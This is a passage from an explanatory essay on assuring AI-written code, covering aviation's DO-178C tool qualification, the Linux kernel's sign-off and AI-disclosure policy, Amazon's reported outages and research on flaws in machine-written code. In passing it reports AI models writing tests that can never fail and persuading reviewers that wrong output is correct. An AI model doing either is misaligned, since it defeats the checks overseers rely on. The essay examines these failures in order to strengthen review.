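The first two rows differ only in sensor 1, the first and third only in sensor 2, and the last two only in the backup. If the tests leave part of the code unexercised, the company has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

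At levels A and B, many of these checks also need *independence*, which means that someone other than an item's developer verifies it. The person who wrote the code can't also write its low-level tests. A tool may do the checking if its check is equivalent to a human's.

According to *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), the instructions to the committee that wrote DO-178C mention the "technology independent nature" of its objectives. The objectives for tracing, testing and coverage don't depend on who wrote the code. The independence requirement comes closest to doing so, because a company has to know who wrote the rudder function to be sure that somebody else checks it.

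### When a tool needs qualification

Manufacturers have long used programs to write parts of other programs, and the 1992 edition of the standard introduced *tool qualification* to deal with them. To qualify a tool is to show that people can trust it well enough to leave its output at least partly unchecked. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, a guide that the FAA sponsored, reproduces the agency's test from that period. A tool needs qualification if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

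1. Could it insert an error into the airborne software, or miss one that is already there?
2. Will its output go without the verification that the standard normally requires?
3. Does it eliminate, reduce or automate a step in the standard?

DO-178C keeps the same principle, and a companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool. The effort required depends on what the tool does and on the level of the software. Of the five tool qualification levels (TQLs), TQL-1 is the strictest.

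| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: it could miss an error, and the company relies on it to cut other steps as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: it could miss an error, but replaces only the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

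These levels come from EASA's guidance, and Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists the same levels with examples. A program that turns a design diagram into code meets criterion 1, and most testing tools meet criterion 3. A TQL-1 tool needs testing nearly as rigorous as that required for level A flight software.

This is a machine-origin duty, but a conditional one. A company can avoid it entirely by checking the output.

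### Checking the model's code

Suppose the manufacturer gives the low-level requirements for the rudder limit to a language model, and the model returns the 200 lines. On the first route, the company treats them as it would a programmer's work. A second engineer reads every line against the requirements. A third writes the tests, including ones with failed and contradictory sensors, and the company runs them and measures coverage. Because the software is level A, someone also checks the object code for anything the compiler added that doesn't trace back to the source.

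The model needs no qualification on this route, because its output gets all the verification the standard requires. The same allowance applied to earlier tools. Kornecki noted in 2007 that manufacturers had used numerous development tools successfully on certified projects without qualifying them.

The route would probably have caught the mistake in the heating controller, where an agent assumed that the temperature hadn't changed when a sensor stopped reporting. If no requirement called for that assumption, the reviewer would have found that the code couldn't be traced to one. If the requirements didn't cover sensors that stop reporting, the tests with failed sensors should have exposed the gap.

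Checking also leaves the company better able to correct the code later. At levels A to C, the source code and a description of its design become part of the aircraft's official design record, though EASA exempts level D. When a company modifies approved software, it has to analyse what the change affects and repeat the necessary verification before releasing it, even if an agent rewrote the code.

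However, the model saves the company little, because writing 200 lines is a small part of the work at level A and the company still pays for all the reviews and tests. The more code a model writes, the more a company will want to skip some of those reviews and tests.

### Qualifying the model instead

On the second route, the company drops the independent code review. The model's output goes into the aircraft, so criterion 1 applies and the company must qualify the model to TQL-1.

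A company qualifying a language model would start with the tool's operational requirements, which describe what the tool does, the environment it runs in, and how it should respond to normal and abnormal input. The company would then have to show that the model meets them. At this level it would also need evidence of how the makers designed, built and tested the model. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) calls this "currently not feasible" for large language models. Seres works for a company that sells an AI product for checking aviation projects. He therefore has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty of using AI, although his company benefits if customers want a specialised system.

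Variable output is the best-known obstacle. Under the 1992 edition, only deterministic tools could qualify, and language models usually aren't deterministic. They choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce two different rudder functions. A company can partly overcome this by turning off the random choice and keeping the model's software and hardware unchanged. Kornecki points out that the standard's definition of a deterministic tool doesn't depend on how the tool produces its output. Even then, a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and a slight rewording of a requirement might still produce very different code.

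Updates are a second problem. EASA expects an analysis of the effects of introducing a new version of a tool or using it differently, and a qualified tool that changes may need further verification. A provider that runs its model in the cloud may replace it every few months. The manufacturer could keep a frozen copy on its own computers, if it can get one, but it would then have to do without improvements or repeat much of the qualification work to adopt them. On the first route, a new model version matters much less because people check whatever it writes. Qualification also applies to one aircraft system at a time, so evidence for the rudder function wouldn't automatically cover the brakes.

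The missing requirements are the hardest obstacle. Kornecki described the development tools of his day as basically translators, which turn one kind of document into another. A conventional code generator accepts a limited set of diagram symbols, and its makers can specify the correct code for each, but a language model accepts anything a person can write in English. "Produce correct code for any requirement" is a goal rather than a testable requirement, because nobody could test it on every possible sentence.

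Kornecki thought that, because of trade secrets, qualifying even a conventional tool would most likely fail unless the tool was in-house or its maker disclosed the design. Disclosure would help less with a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no engineer wrote a requirement for any of them that the provider could disclose.

He also explained that few companies would try to qualify a development tool, because checking its output takes much less effort and leads to the same result. This reasoning still clearly holds when the output is 200 lines long.

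A third option is to qualify a checker instead of the model. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers *formal methods*, the use of mathematical proof to show that software has a given property. The model could write the rudder function and a proof that the limit never exceeds the safe value, and a small conventional program could check the proof. Because that program could miss an error but not insert one, it would need only TQL-4 or TQL-5, even for level A. It could also be deterministic and have complete requirements. Someone would still have to confirm that the mathematical statement matches what the aircraft needs, and many properties are hard to state mathematically. But for the parts of a program that suit proof, this looks like the most practical way to rely on machine-written code without reading all of it.

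### One model as writer and checker

Companies may use AI to write more than the code. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) proposes using fine-tuned language models to generate both the high-level requirements for airborne software and the more detailed models derived from them. A company could plausibly have one AI model write the rudder limit's requirements, code and tests.

If the same model wrote the requirements, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding could affect all three. Airspeed, for example, has several definitions, and at high altitude true airspeed, the aircraft's actual speed through the air, is much greater than the speed shown on the pilot's instruments. If the model wrongly assumed true airspeed when it wrote the requirements, the code would implement the wrong requirement and still pass its tests, with perfect traceability and complete coverage.

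Seres describes a test that is useless in a different way. An engineer has a language model generate tests for a function that converts a sensor signal into a temperature. One test takes its expected answer from the function itself, so it compares the function's output with itself and never fails. It still runs the code, so it can count towards structural coverage, which shows which parts of a program the tests reached but not whether any test could have failed.

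Starting a new session for each task would not create independence in the ordinary sense. The standard's definition refers to people, and two sessions of one model have the same training and probably miss many of the same errors. Using a model from a different company should help somewhat, but it may have been trained on much of the same public code. There is no agreed measure of how different two models must be to count as independent.

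It is also unclear who counts as the developer when an engineer writes a prompt and then carefully reviews the code the model produces. If the model is the developer, the engineer's review looks independent. If the model is only a tool, the engineer is the developer, and the company needs a second person to review the code. The second interpretation fits the standard's treatment of tools better. It is also safer, because an engineer who confused two kinds of airspeed in the prompt is likely to overlook the same confusion in the code.

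Independence is still possible if people keep certain jobs. One engineer could write or thoroughly check the requirements, and another could work out the expected test results from them without seeing the model's code. The model could still produce the code and the routine parts of the tests. Seres recommends recording which items came from AI and whether anyone has reviewed them. Without that record, a company couldn't show that the writer and the checker were different.

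The table of tool levels sets a lenient standard for models that write tests. If a model only writes tests and nobody reviews them, it can miss an error in the software but can't insert one, so it would probably fall under criterion 3 and need only TQL-5. At that level, a company doesn't need evidence of how the tool's makers built it. That is reasonable for a program that counts executed lines, but a model might write tests that can never fail.

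### What regulators have said about generative AI

Most official work on AI in aviation concerns AI that runs aboard the aircraft, such as a system that recognises runways in camera images. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that machine learning infers functions from data, whereas conventional engineers code them from requirements. No one can trace a trained network's behaviour line by line. The rudder function presents a different problem, because the language model that wrote it stays on the ground and the 200 lines it produced are ordinary code that an engineer can trace like any other.

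In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, they cover systems that learn from data, with generative AI to follow later. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that adds more techniques and considers operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft includes language models but would allow off-the-shelf ones only under strict limits on how critical their job is.

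The standards bodies have concentrated on the same area. EUROCAE and its American partner SAE are preparing ED-324, whose title refers to "Aeronautical Products Implementing AI" (Unmanned Airspace, *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*). Publication was planned for the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. A manufacturer that used a language model to write a rudder function wouldn't be putting AI in the aircraft, so ED-324 doesn't obviously apply to it.

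There is much less on AI that helps write the software. EASA (2026) gives the clearest statement in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It writes that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Otherwise, a company that relies on the outputs in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This applies the existing principle for tools to AI, although a conference paper isn't binding. The agency also warns that people may trust AI too much and that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself, so a quick approval by a tired engineer shouldn't count as verification.

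*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists trustworthy AI tools as a strand of work separate from the rulemaking on AI systems. The November 2025 draft may also address the worry about AI checkers. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* (120magl), a secondary summary, it excludes AI verification tools that have no independent human checks. If that is accurate, a company couldn't use the draft's specifications to get such a tool approved. Interest in the tools is growing anyway. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that AI systems for certification work were shown alongside cockpit systems in Cologne in September 2026.

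The FAA appears to have said less. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) is an interim policy that covers only the agency's own employees and contractors and ends in March 2026. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a general approach to making AI safe in aviation. *BWB and AI*, an article by the consultancy JDA Solutions about an aircraft designed with AI, finds no FAA rule or advisory circular on AI-based aircraft design. The consultancy expects the agency to treat AI output as design data that must meet the existing requirements. If the FAA takes the same view of software, the rudder function would go through DO-178C like any other code.

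### Cars and medical devices

The main standards for cars and medical devices also allow a company to rely on checking. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, a company rates each software tool by whether its errors could affect safety and how likely other steps are to catch them. If the other steps are very likely to catch them, the tool needs no qualification. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three classes, with class C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, but it has no equivalent of aviation's five tool levels. Device makers generally validate the software they use under a separate quality standard, ISO 13485, and the effort required depends on the risk. A company could therefore use a language model to write code for a brake controller or an insulin pump without qualifying the model as an aviation company would, as long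 as it did the required checks. More specific guidance may come from ISO 22440, a draft standard on AI and functional safety, which ELISA notes has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### Were the checks designed for human mistakes?

Critics can fairly object that these standards grew out of decades of experience with human programmers. *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, from the American aerospace industry association AIA, describes DO-178C's processes as minimising errors "through human actions in design, implementation and verification". Human mistakes often leave clues. A programmer who doesn't understand a requirement may ask about it, or write awkward code that makes a reviewer suspicious. But a language model can misunderstand the requirement and still produce tidy code with a confident explanation, and Seres warns that models are very good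 at convincing people their output is correct.

The usual reply is that most of the objectives concern the code and the evidence for it, regardless of the kind of mistake the writer made. If the code lets the rudder move too far at 300 knots, a test of the rudder limit fails whether a person or a model made the error. This reply is convincing for any fault that a test based on an independently written requirement can detect.

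The case for checking the output is weaker for rare faults, because tests can't provide all the confidence aviation needs. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which 120magl gives as less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no company can demonstrate this by running the software. Some of the confidence has to come from a disciplined process, and the industry has mainly used that process with people and conventional tools. Evidence on how AI-written code fails could show whether that experience applies to it.

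DO-178C also makes the question hard to settle because it doesn't fully explain why its objectives should produce safe software. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument and observed that the reasons connecting evidence to conclusions are "difficult to discern". If the standard explained which errors each review was meant to catch, engineers could judge whether the review would still catch them in code written by a model.

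Companies can add checks for the new kinds of error without waiting for another edition of DO-178C. In *mutation testing*, engineers put faults into a copy of the code and see whether the tests fail. They might change the rudder limit from 5 degrees to 15. A test that takes its expected answer from the function would still pass, which would show the engineers that it can't catch this error. DO-178C doesn't require this technique, and it would be just as useful for tests that a person wrote.

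## Human sign-off: the Linux kernel and Amazon

Most software doesn't go through checks like those in DO-178C. Many projects rely on a *sign-off*, a named person's statement that they have checked a change and take responsibility for it. The Linux kernel has used sign-offs since 2004, and in 2026 its developers documented how they apply to code from AI tools. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had started requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies.

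### What the kernel's policy requires

Kernel contributors send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. Maintainers, who each look after part of the kernel, decide which patches to accept. Every patch includes a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives the contributor's name and email address.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the sign-off line. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An agent may find a bug, write a fix and test it, and the document sets out nine steps for doing so. But the agent must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself.

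The sign-off refers to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, a short text that other projects also use. The clauses are the same in OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, for example, which covers an email program. A contributor who signs certifies one of three things:

- they created the patch, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
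- it builds on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable open-source licence, which allows them to submit it;
- another person who had certified one of these things gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

Contributors also agree that the project may keep a public record of the contribution and the sign-off indefinitely. Maintainers add their own sign-offs as they pass a patch on, so an accepted patch usually carries a chain of names.

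The kernel's policy excludes agents from this chain because only humans can "legally certify" the Certificate. The Certificate's wording suggests a fuller explanation. A signer claims a legal right to submit the code and vouches for its origin to the best of their knowledge. An AI agent has no legal rights, and nobody could sue it for a false statement. The Federal Circuit faced a similar problem with Stephen Thaler's machine DABUS, which could not swear that it believed itself to be an inventor.

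A patch that an agent wrote from only a goal doesn't fit the Certificate well. The submitter can hardly claim to have created it, it may not be based on earlier licensed work, and no other person has certified it. It may also have no copyright owner. The policy leaves the submitter to decide which clause applies. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes an exchange about this problem. One developer asked how maintainers could know that AI-written code was free of other people's copyrighted material. Sasha Levin, who later drafted much of the policy, replied that the submitter's sign-off was for that purpose. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, observed that submitters probably can't judge this any better than maintainers can.

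The Certificate doesn't cover whether the code works. Steve Rostedt, another kernel developer, suggested in 2025 that the documentation should treat a sign-off as indicating that the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it. That would have made the sign-off a promise of real oversight. The AI policy requires the submitter to review the code and take responsibility for it, but doesn't mention being able to fix it.

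### How the disclosure rule came about

The debate began in June 2025, when Levin told a conference that he had used a large language model (LLM) to write a kernel patch. The maintainer who had accepted the patch was among those surprised. Levin and another developer, David Alan Gilbert, then proposed tags to mark such patches.

Some developers wanted to settle first whether the kernel should accept AI-written patches. David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who couldn't explain their own code and would just pass his questions to the tool. Kees Cook replied that a ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Supporters of disclosure hoped it would let them trace every patch from a tool that turned out to produce a certain kind of bug or reproduce copyrighted code. They struggled to decide how much AI help should require disclosure. Rostedt proposed that contributors should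 disclose any algorithm an AI tool had created for them, which would have exempted most autocomplete.

The maintainers discussed the question at their annual summit in December 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The written policy, released with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, didn't repeat the objection to purely machine-generated work.

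The original policy asked for an "Assisted-by" tag that named the AI tool, the exact model version and any specialised analysis tools. Contributors didn't have to list ordinary tools such as editors and compilers. The signer was responsible for the patch whether a person or a machine had written it, but the disclosure rule applied only when a machine had helped. The tag gave maintainers a small record of the patch's origin.

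### Why the maintainers dropped the tag

The tag lasted about half a year. On 1 July 2026, Brauner (2026), who maintains part of the kernel, complained on the mailing list that the tags had turned the kernel's history into free advertising for AI companies. He proposed shortening them to "Assisted-by: LLM", though he would have preferred no disclosure rule at all. Corbet (2026) replied with the two reasons he remembered for naming models. If a court ruled against a model over copyright, or if a model tended to create certain security flaws, the project could find the patches that model had helped with. He couldn't say whether either reason would prove useful.

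The next version of the policy adopted the short tag, which could serve neither purpose because it no longer identified the model. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested instead recording what the LLM had done, such as design, code or tests. That would have been more useful to reviewers, because they can check a design differently from tests.

The remaining purpose was to alert reviewers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, wanted to know when a contributor had used an LLM so he could review the patch accordingly. Layton (2026) asked what maintainers would do with the information. They might look harder at a tagged patch, ignore it or just collect statistics, and each use required a different kind of record.

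Few contributors complied in any case. Corbet found the tag on 706 changes in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. In the next version's development cycle, 1,884 of 18,533 changes had it, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that 90% of contributors used LLMs, but this doesn't give a compliance rate because it counts people rather than patches. If LLMs had helped with even half of the changes in the later cycle, a hypothetical share, contributors would have tagged only about one in five of those. Contributors who tagged their work were probably more careful than average, so statistics based on the tags could have made AI-assisted patches look safer than they were.

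Some contributors had never read the rule. Corbet had pointed out that the kernel's main guide to submitting patches didn't mention it at first. Others didn't disclose that they had used AI because they feared a backlash. Corbet also reported that at least one maintainer removed the tags before accepting patches.

On 8 October, at a summit in Prague, the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that Kroah-Hartman also came to agree. By early November the policy no longer had a section on attribution. When the developer Laurent Pinchart argued that the kernel still needed to set expectations about AI, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sarcastically told him to give up compilers and write in assembler, a language close to the processor's own instructions. A compiler is a poor comparison for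 a coding agent, but Torvalds's main demand doesn't depend on that comparison. He expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. They suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches. The companion *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also remains, and applies when a tool, rather than a person in the chain of sign-offs, created a meaningful amount of the content. It covers older tools as well as chatbots and, according to the note that introduced it, contains no new rules. Its stated purpose is to use reviewers' scarce time well.

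The main thing lost is a permanent record beside the code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether an LLM introduced them. This is true, but so few contributors used the tag that nobody could reliably tell before either. A maintainer fixing one bug mostly needs to know what the code does. The model's name is useful for finding other patches with the same flaw, but the short tag had already omitted it.

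### Enforcing disclosure and responsibility

A disclosure rule is hard to enforce because maintainers can rarely prove that a contributor broke it. Vlastimil Babka, a maintainer, pointed out that someone who submits obvious AI output can deny it. The rule then penalises honest contributors, whose patches get extra scrutiny that those who keep quiet avoid. Pinchart replied that people who lie lose maintainers' trust. Stoakes (2026) had tried to apply this to a contributor who, on overwhelming evidence, had submitted poor AI-generated work. He told them they would have to rebuild trust, but other developers disagreed with him, and a long and draining argument followed.

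Responsibility is easier to enforce because nobody has to establish who wrote the patch. Al Viro, a veteran kernel developer, wanted somebody behind every patch who could "handle active questioning" about it. A maintainer can ask why a function is necessary or what happens when memory runs out, and reject the patch if the answer is poor. These questions test the contributor's understanding directly. But a contributor can paste them into an AI tool, as Hildenbrand feared, so the test becomes weaker as the tools get better at answering.

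The policy names no penalty, and "full responsibility" doesn't mean paying for damage. Under the EU directive, the company that builds the kernel into its product is liable for that. A careless signer mainly risks losing the maintainers' trust, which matters far more to someone who has contributed for years than to a stranger who sends one patch. Stoakes expects that newcomers will start with no trust and have to earn it, which he regrets. An open-source project that makes it hard for newcomers to contribute may eventually run short of maintainers.

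In October, Torvalds submitted ten patches for an old problem that slows the kernel when many processors read the same file. Claude Code had written the implementation, tests and initial documentation under his direction, and he had run the speed tests. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations happens first, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Few people understand the kernel better than Torvalds, yet he had signed off on the patches without noticing the fault. The project caught it because other people who knew the code could read it. Torvalds was then able to hand the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had already worked on the same problem.

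AI tools now do some of this reviewing. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that developers have obtained a budget for Meta's models and run several AI models on each patch to filter out false findings. These tools can comment on a patch, but a person still has to sign it.

### Projects that keep AI-written code out

Some projects use a human-author rule instead. In 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of Linux that users build from source code, banned AI-generated contributions, citing copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns. Corbet wrote in 2025 that QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, had essentially banned them too. NetBSD, another operating system, classes LLM-generated code as "tainted", which means it needs written approval from the core developers. This rule is closer to a sign-off than to a ban, because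 named people can let the code in and would presumably answer for that decision.

One practical advantage of a ban over disclosure is that maintainers can close a patch they suspect came from an AI tool without spending an hour explaining what is wrong with it. Stoakes called the imbalance between quick AI generation and slow human review an existential problem for open source, and a ban reduces that imbalance even if maintainers sometimes guess wrong.

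But a violation of a ban is no easier to prove than a missing tag, and a ban gives people who use AI anyway a stronger reason to hide it. A ban also applies the wrong test if the aim is to keep somebody in charge of the code. It excludes a machine-written fix that its submitter has studied line by line, but still allows a muddled patch that someone typed by hand to be reviewed. Gentoo's copyright and ethical concerns are different because they depend on how the code was produced, so they would remain even if the submitter understood it fully.

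### The Amazon outages

Amazon's online shop had several outages in early March 2026. In one, which lasted about six hours, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed a "software code deployment".

The Financial Times then reported on an internal briefing note and an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's technology. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the note identified a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a large part of the system. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes and said Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards for new uses of generative AI. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon had always reviewed code, but an approval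 rule for AI-assisted work was new.

Amazon disputed most of this in its comments to Rogelberg (2026) for *‘Proceed with caution’*. The company told her that managers had discussed the outages at a regular weekly meeting, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that in the one AI-related incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". *Governing AI Agents*, an analysis from the Wharton business school, quotes this explanation but still treats the new approval rule as fact.

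An engineer who acts on an agent's advice makes an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code, so the briefing note and Amazon's denial could both be accurate on that point. The two accounts of the outages still conflict over how many incidents involved AI and whether the approval rule existed. Perhaps Treadwell proposed a rule that the company never adopted, but neither side has said so.

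If Amazon's explanation is right, the wiki incident is a problem for any rule based on who wrote the code, because a human made the change after getting mistaken advice from a machine. A duty to label AI-written code would not have covered the change, and a rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered it only if the engineer had thought to mention the advice. A senior engineer might have approved the change anyway, since the error was in an outdated page that the reviewer had no particular reason to open.

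### The moral crumple zone

The reported rule at Amazon also differs from the kernel's in who signs. A kernel contributor answers for a patch they chose to make with a tool they chose to use, while a senior engineer at Amazon would have answered for changes colleagues had made with AI tools, possibly at a pace somebody else had set.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the danger in such arrangements a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had switched off after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to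 take over in conditions they had hardly practised for. Much of the public blame fell on them.

Suppose a senior engineer approves changes for eight junior colleagues, who each use coding agents to produce six a day. At ten minutes per change, the 48 reviews would fill an eight-hour day, so she would skim most of them. If one of those changes took down the checkout, the record would show her name and the time of her approval, but not who had decided that eight people with agents needed only one reviewer. The company could discipline her without reconsidering that decision.

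The usual reply is that a signer can refuse, so it is fair to hold her accountable for a change she could have stopped but chose not to, much as it was fair to ask whether Maxime Boonen knew what his trading software might do. This reply works fairly well for the kernel, where nobody can force a maintainer to accept a patch. Even there, Babka thought maintainers needed more freedom to postpone work that looked like careless AI output without being accused of neglecting their duties.

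Refusing is harder for an employee. Amazon had cut 16,000 jobs in January, two months before the outages, and an engineer who blocked dozens of changes a week might well worry about her own job. To give her real power to refuse, the company would have to let her refusal stand unless a manager overruled it in writing. The manager's name should then replace hers on the approval. She would also need enough time to read what she signs. When the queue grows too long, the company should slow the agents or add reviewers, because telling her to read faster turns the review into a formality.

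She would also need to see the instructions the agent received, its session log and the documents it relied on. These could reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the finished code, such as relying on an outdated wiki page. She would need a way to reverse a change after release, and enough knowledge of the system to do it safely, which Knight Capital's engineers lacked.

A company could check whether its signers have this power by counting how often they refuse and looking at what happened after each refusal. If reviewers approve thousands of changes and never reject one, it is much more likely that they lack the time or authority to say no than that the code is perfect.

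## What is known about AI-written code and human review

A company that counts how often its reviewers reject changes can't interpret the number unless it knows roughly how many of those changes were faulty. Other accountability rules depend on how often machine-written code fails, whether anyone can tell that a machine wrote it, and how well people review it. Researchers have published a lot on these questions since 2025, mostly about single functions and small changes.

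### Does machine-written code have more faults?

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is one of the largest comparisons of human-written and AI-written code, covering 787,562 functions, the small building blocks of a program. The human-written functions came from open-source projects in Python, Java and C. AI models wrote their own versions from each function's name, inputs and short description, and automatic checkers then scanned all of the code. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security warning.

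| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

All three models did worse than people in Python and Java, though Qwen was only slightly worse in Python. In C the rates were close, and the models' code had fewer severe warnings about memory errors. But the models' functions were only about half as long as people's, probably because they left out error handling and unusual cases, so even in C the models had more warnings per line.

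Warnings about ordinary defects followed no clear pattern. In Python, 55% of the human-written functions had at least one, compared with 39% for the OpenAI model and 62% for Qwen. Nearly half of the warnings about human-written code came from one rule against using parts of a program that are internal by convention. Experienced programmers often break this rule on purpose, so a different choice of rules could change which code looks more careless.

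These results are partly out of date, because the OpenAI model in the Python and Java tests was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Improta and colleagues also gave 600 tasks to the much newer Claude Opus 4.8, whose code triggered defect warnings on about two thirds of them and security warnings on about a third. They chose tasks that tended to produce warnings, so these rates aren't comparable with those in the table.

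The humans and the model in this comparison also didn't have the same task. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, make this objection to an earlier version of the study. A human author knew the rest of the program and may have had years to fix the function, while the model saw only a description. Egli and Balebako mention another study that gave people and models the same instructions, but one person wrote all of its human code. They conclude that the published comparisons contradict each other.

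Studies of real projects can look at newer tools, but the people and tasks in them differ even more. *SWE-chat* (2026) examines changes from real sessions with coding agents. "Vibe-coded" changes, where people left the writing to the agent, added 0.47 security warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for changes people wrote alone and 0.15 for those they wrote with an agent. If that difference is real, human involvement matters more than whether a machine took part.

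Agents do better on other measures. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which can stop other programs from working with the changed code, in 3.45% of 23,333 patches from five coding agents and 7.40% of 36,991 human patches. One possible reason is that people give agents more self-contained jobs. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that changes involving AI were smaller than matched changes without it, but slightly more likely to need a follow-up fix and slower to stabilise. Developers also used AI less in the month before a release, so they may have avoided using it for the most delicate work.

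Differences between AI products can be larger than the difference between people and machines. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), 2.2% of human pull requests (proposed changes) seemed to contain a password or key written directly into the code. The odds were much lower for agents overall, but the rate was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for both Codex and Cursor. A rule requiring extra checks for all machine-written code would treat these products alike.

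Most controlled experiments with programmers are older. In 2023, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure, as *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) recounts. A randomised trial with novices, by Sandoval and colleagues, found no harm to security. The most relevant trial on correcting code is *Echoes of AI* (2025), in which developers modified code that others had written with or without an AI assistant. It gives no reliable evidence that the AI-assisted code took longer to change, and the original developer's skill mattered more than whether they had used an assistant. The assistants were early ones that worked alongside a programmer, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote alone.

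Together, these findings are weak support for a rule based on authorship alone. Security is the strongest reason for extra checks, particularly when nobody has worked on the code with the agent. But the evidence for that relies on automatic warnings, and a regulator could apply the checks to unreviewed code that handles passwords or network traffic, regardless of who wrote it.

### Do different programs share the same mistakes?

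In 1986, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers working separately make different mistakes. They asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents from five suppliers, 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. The researchers then ran each of the 48 on a million random inputs. More than half never failed. If the others had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Using a different company's agent often didn't prevent shared failures.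 Of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Many of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller one may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (5, 1) and (10, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly decide that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

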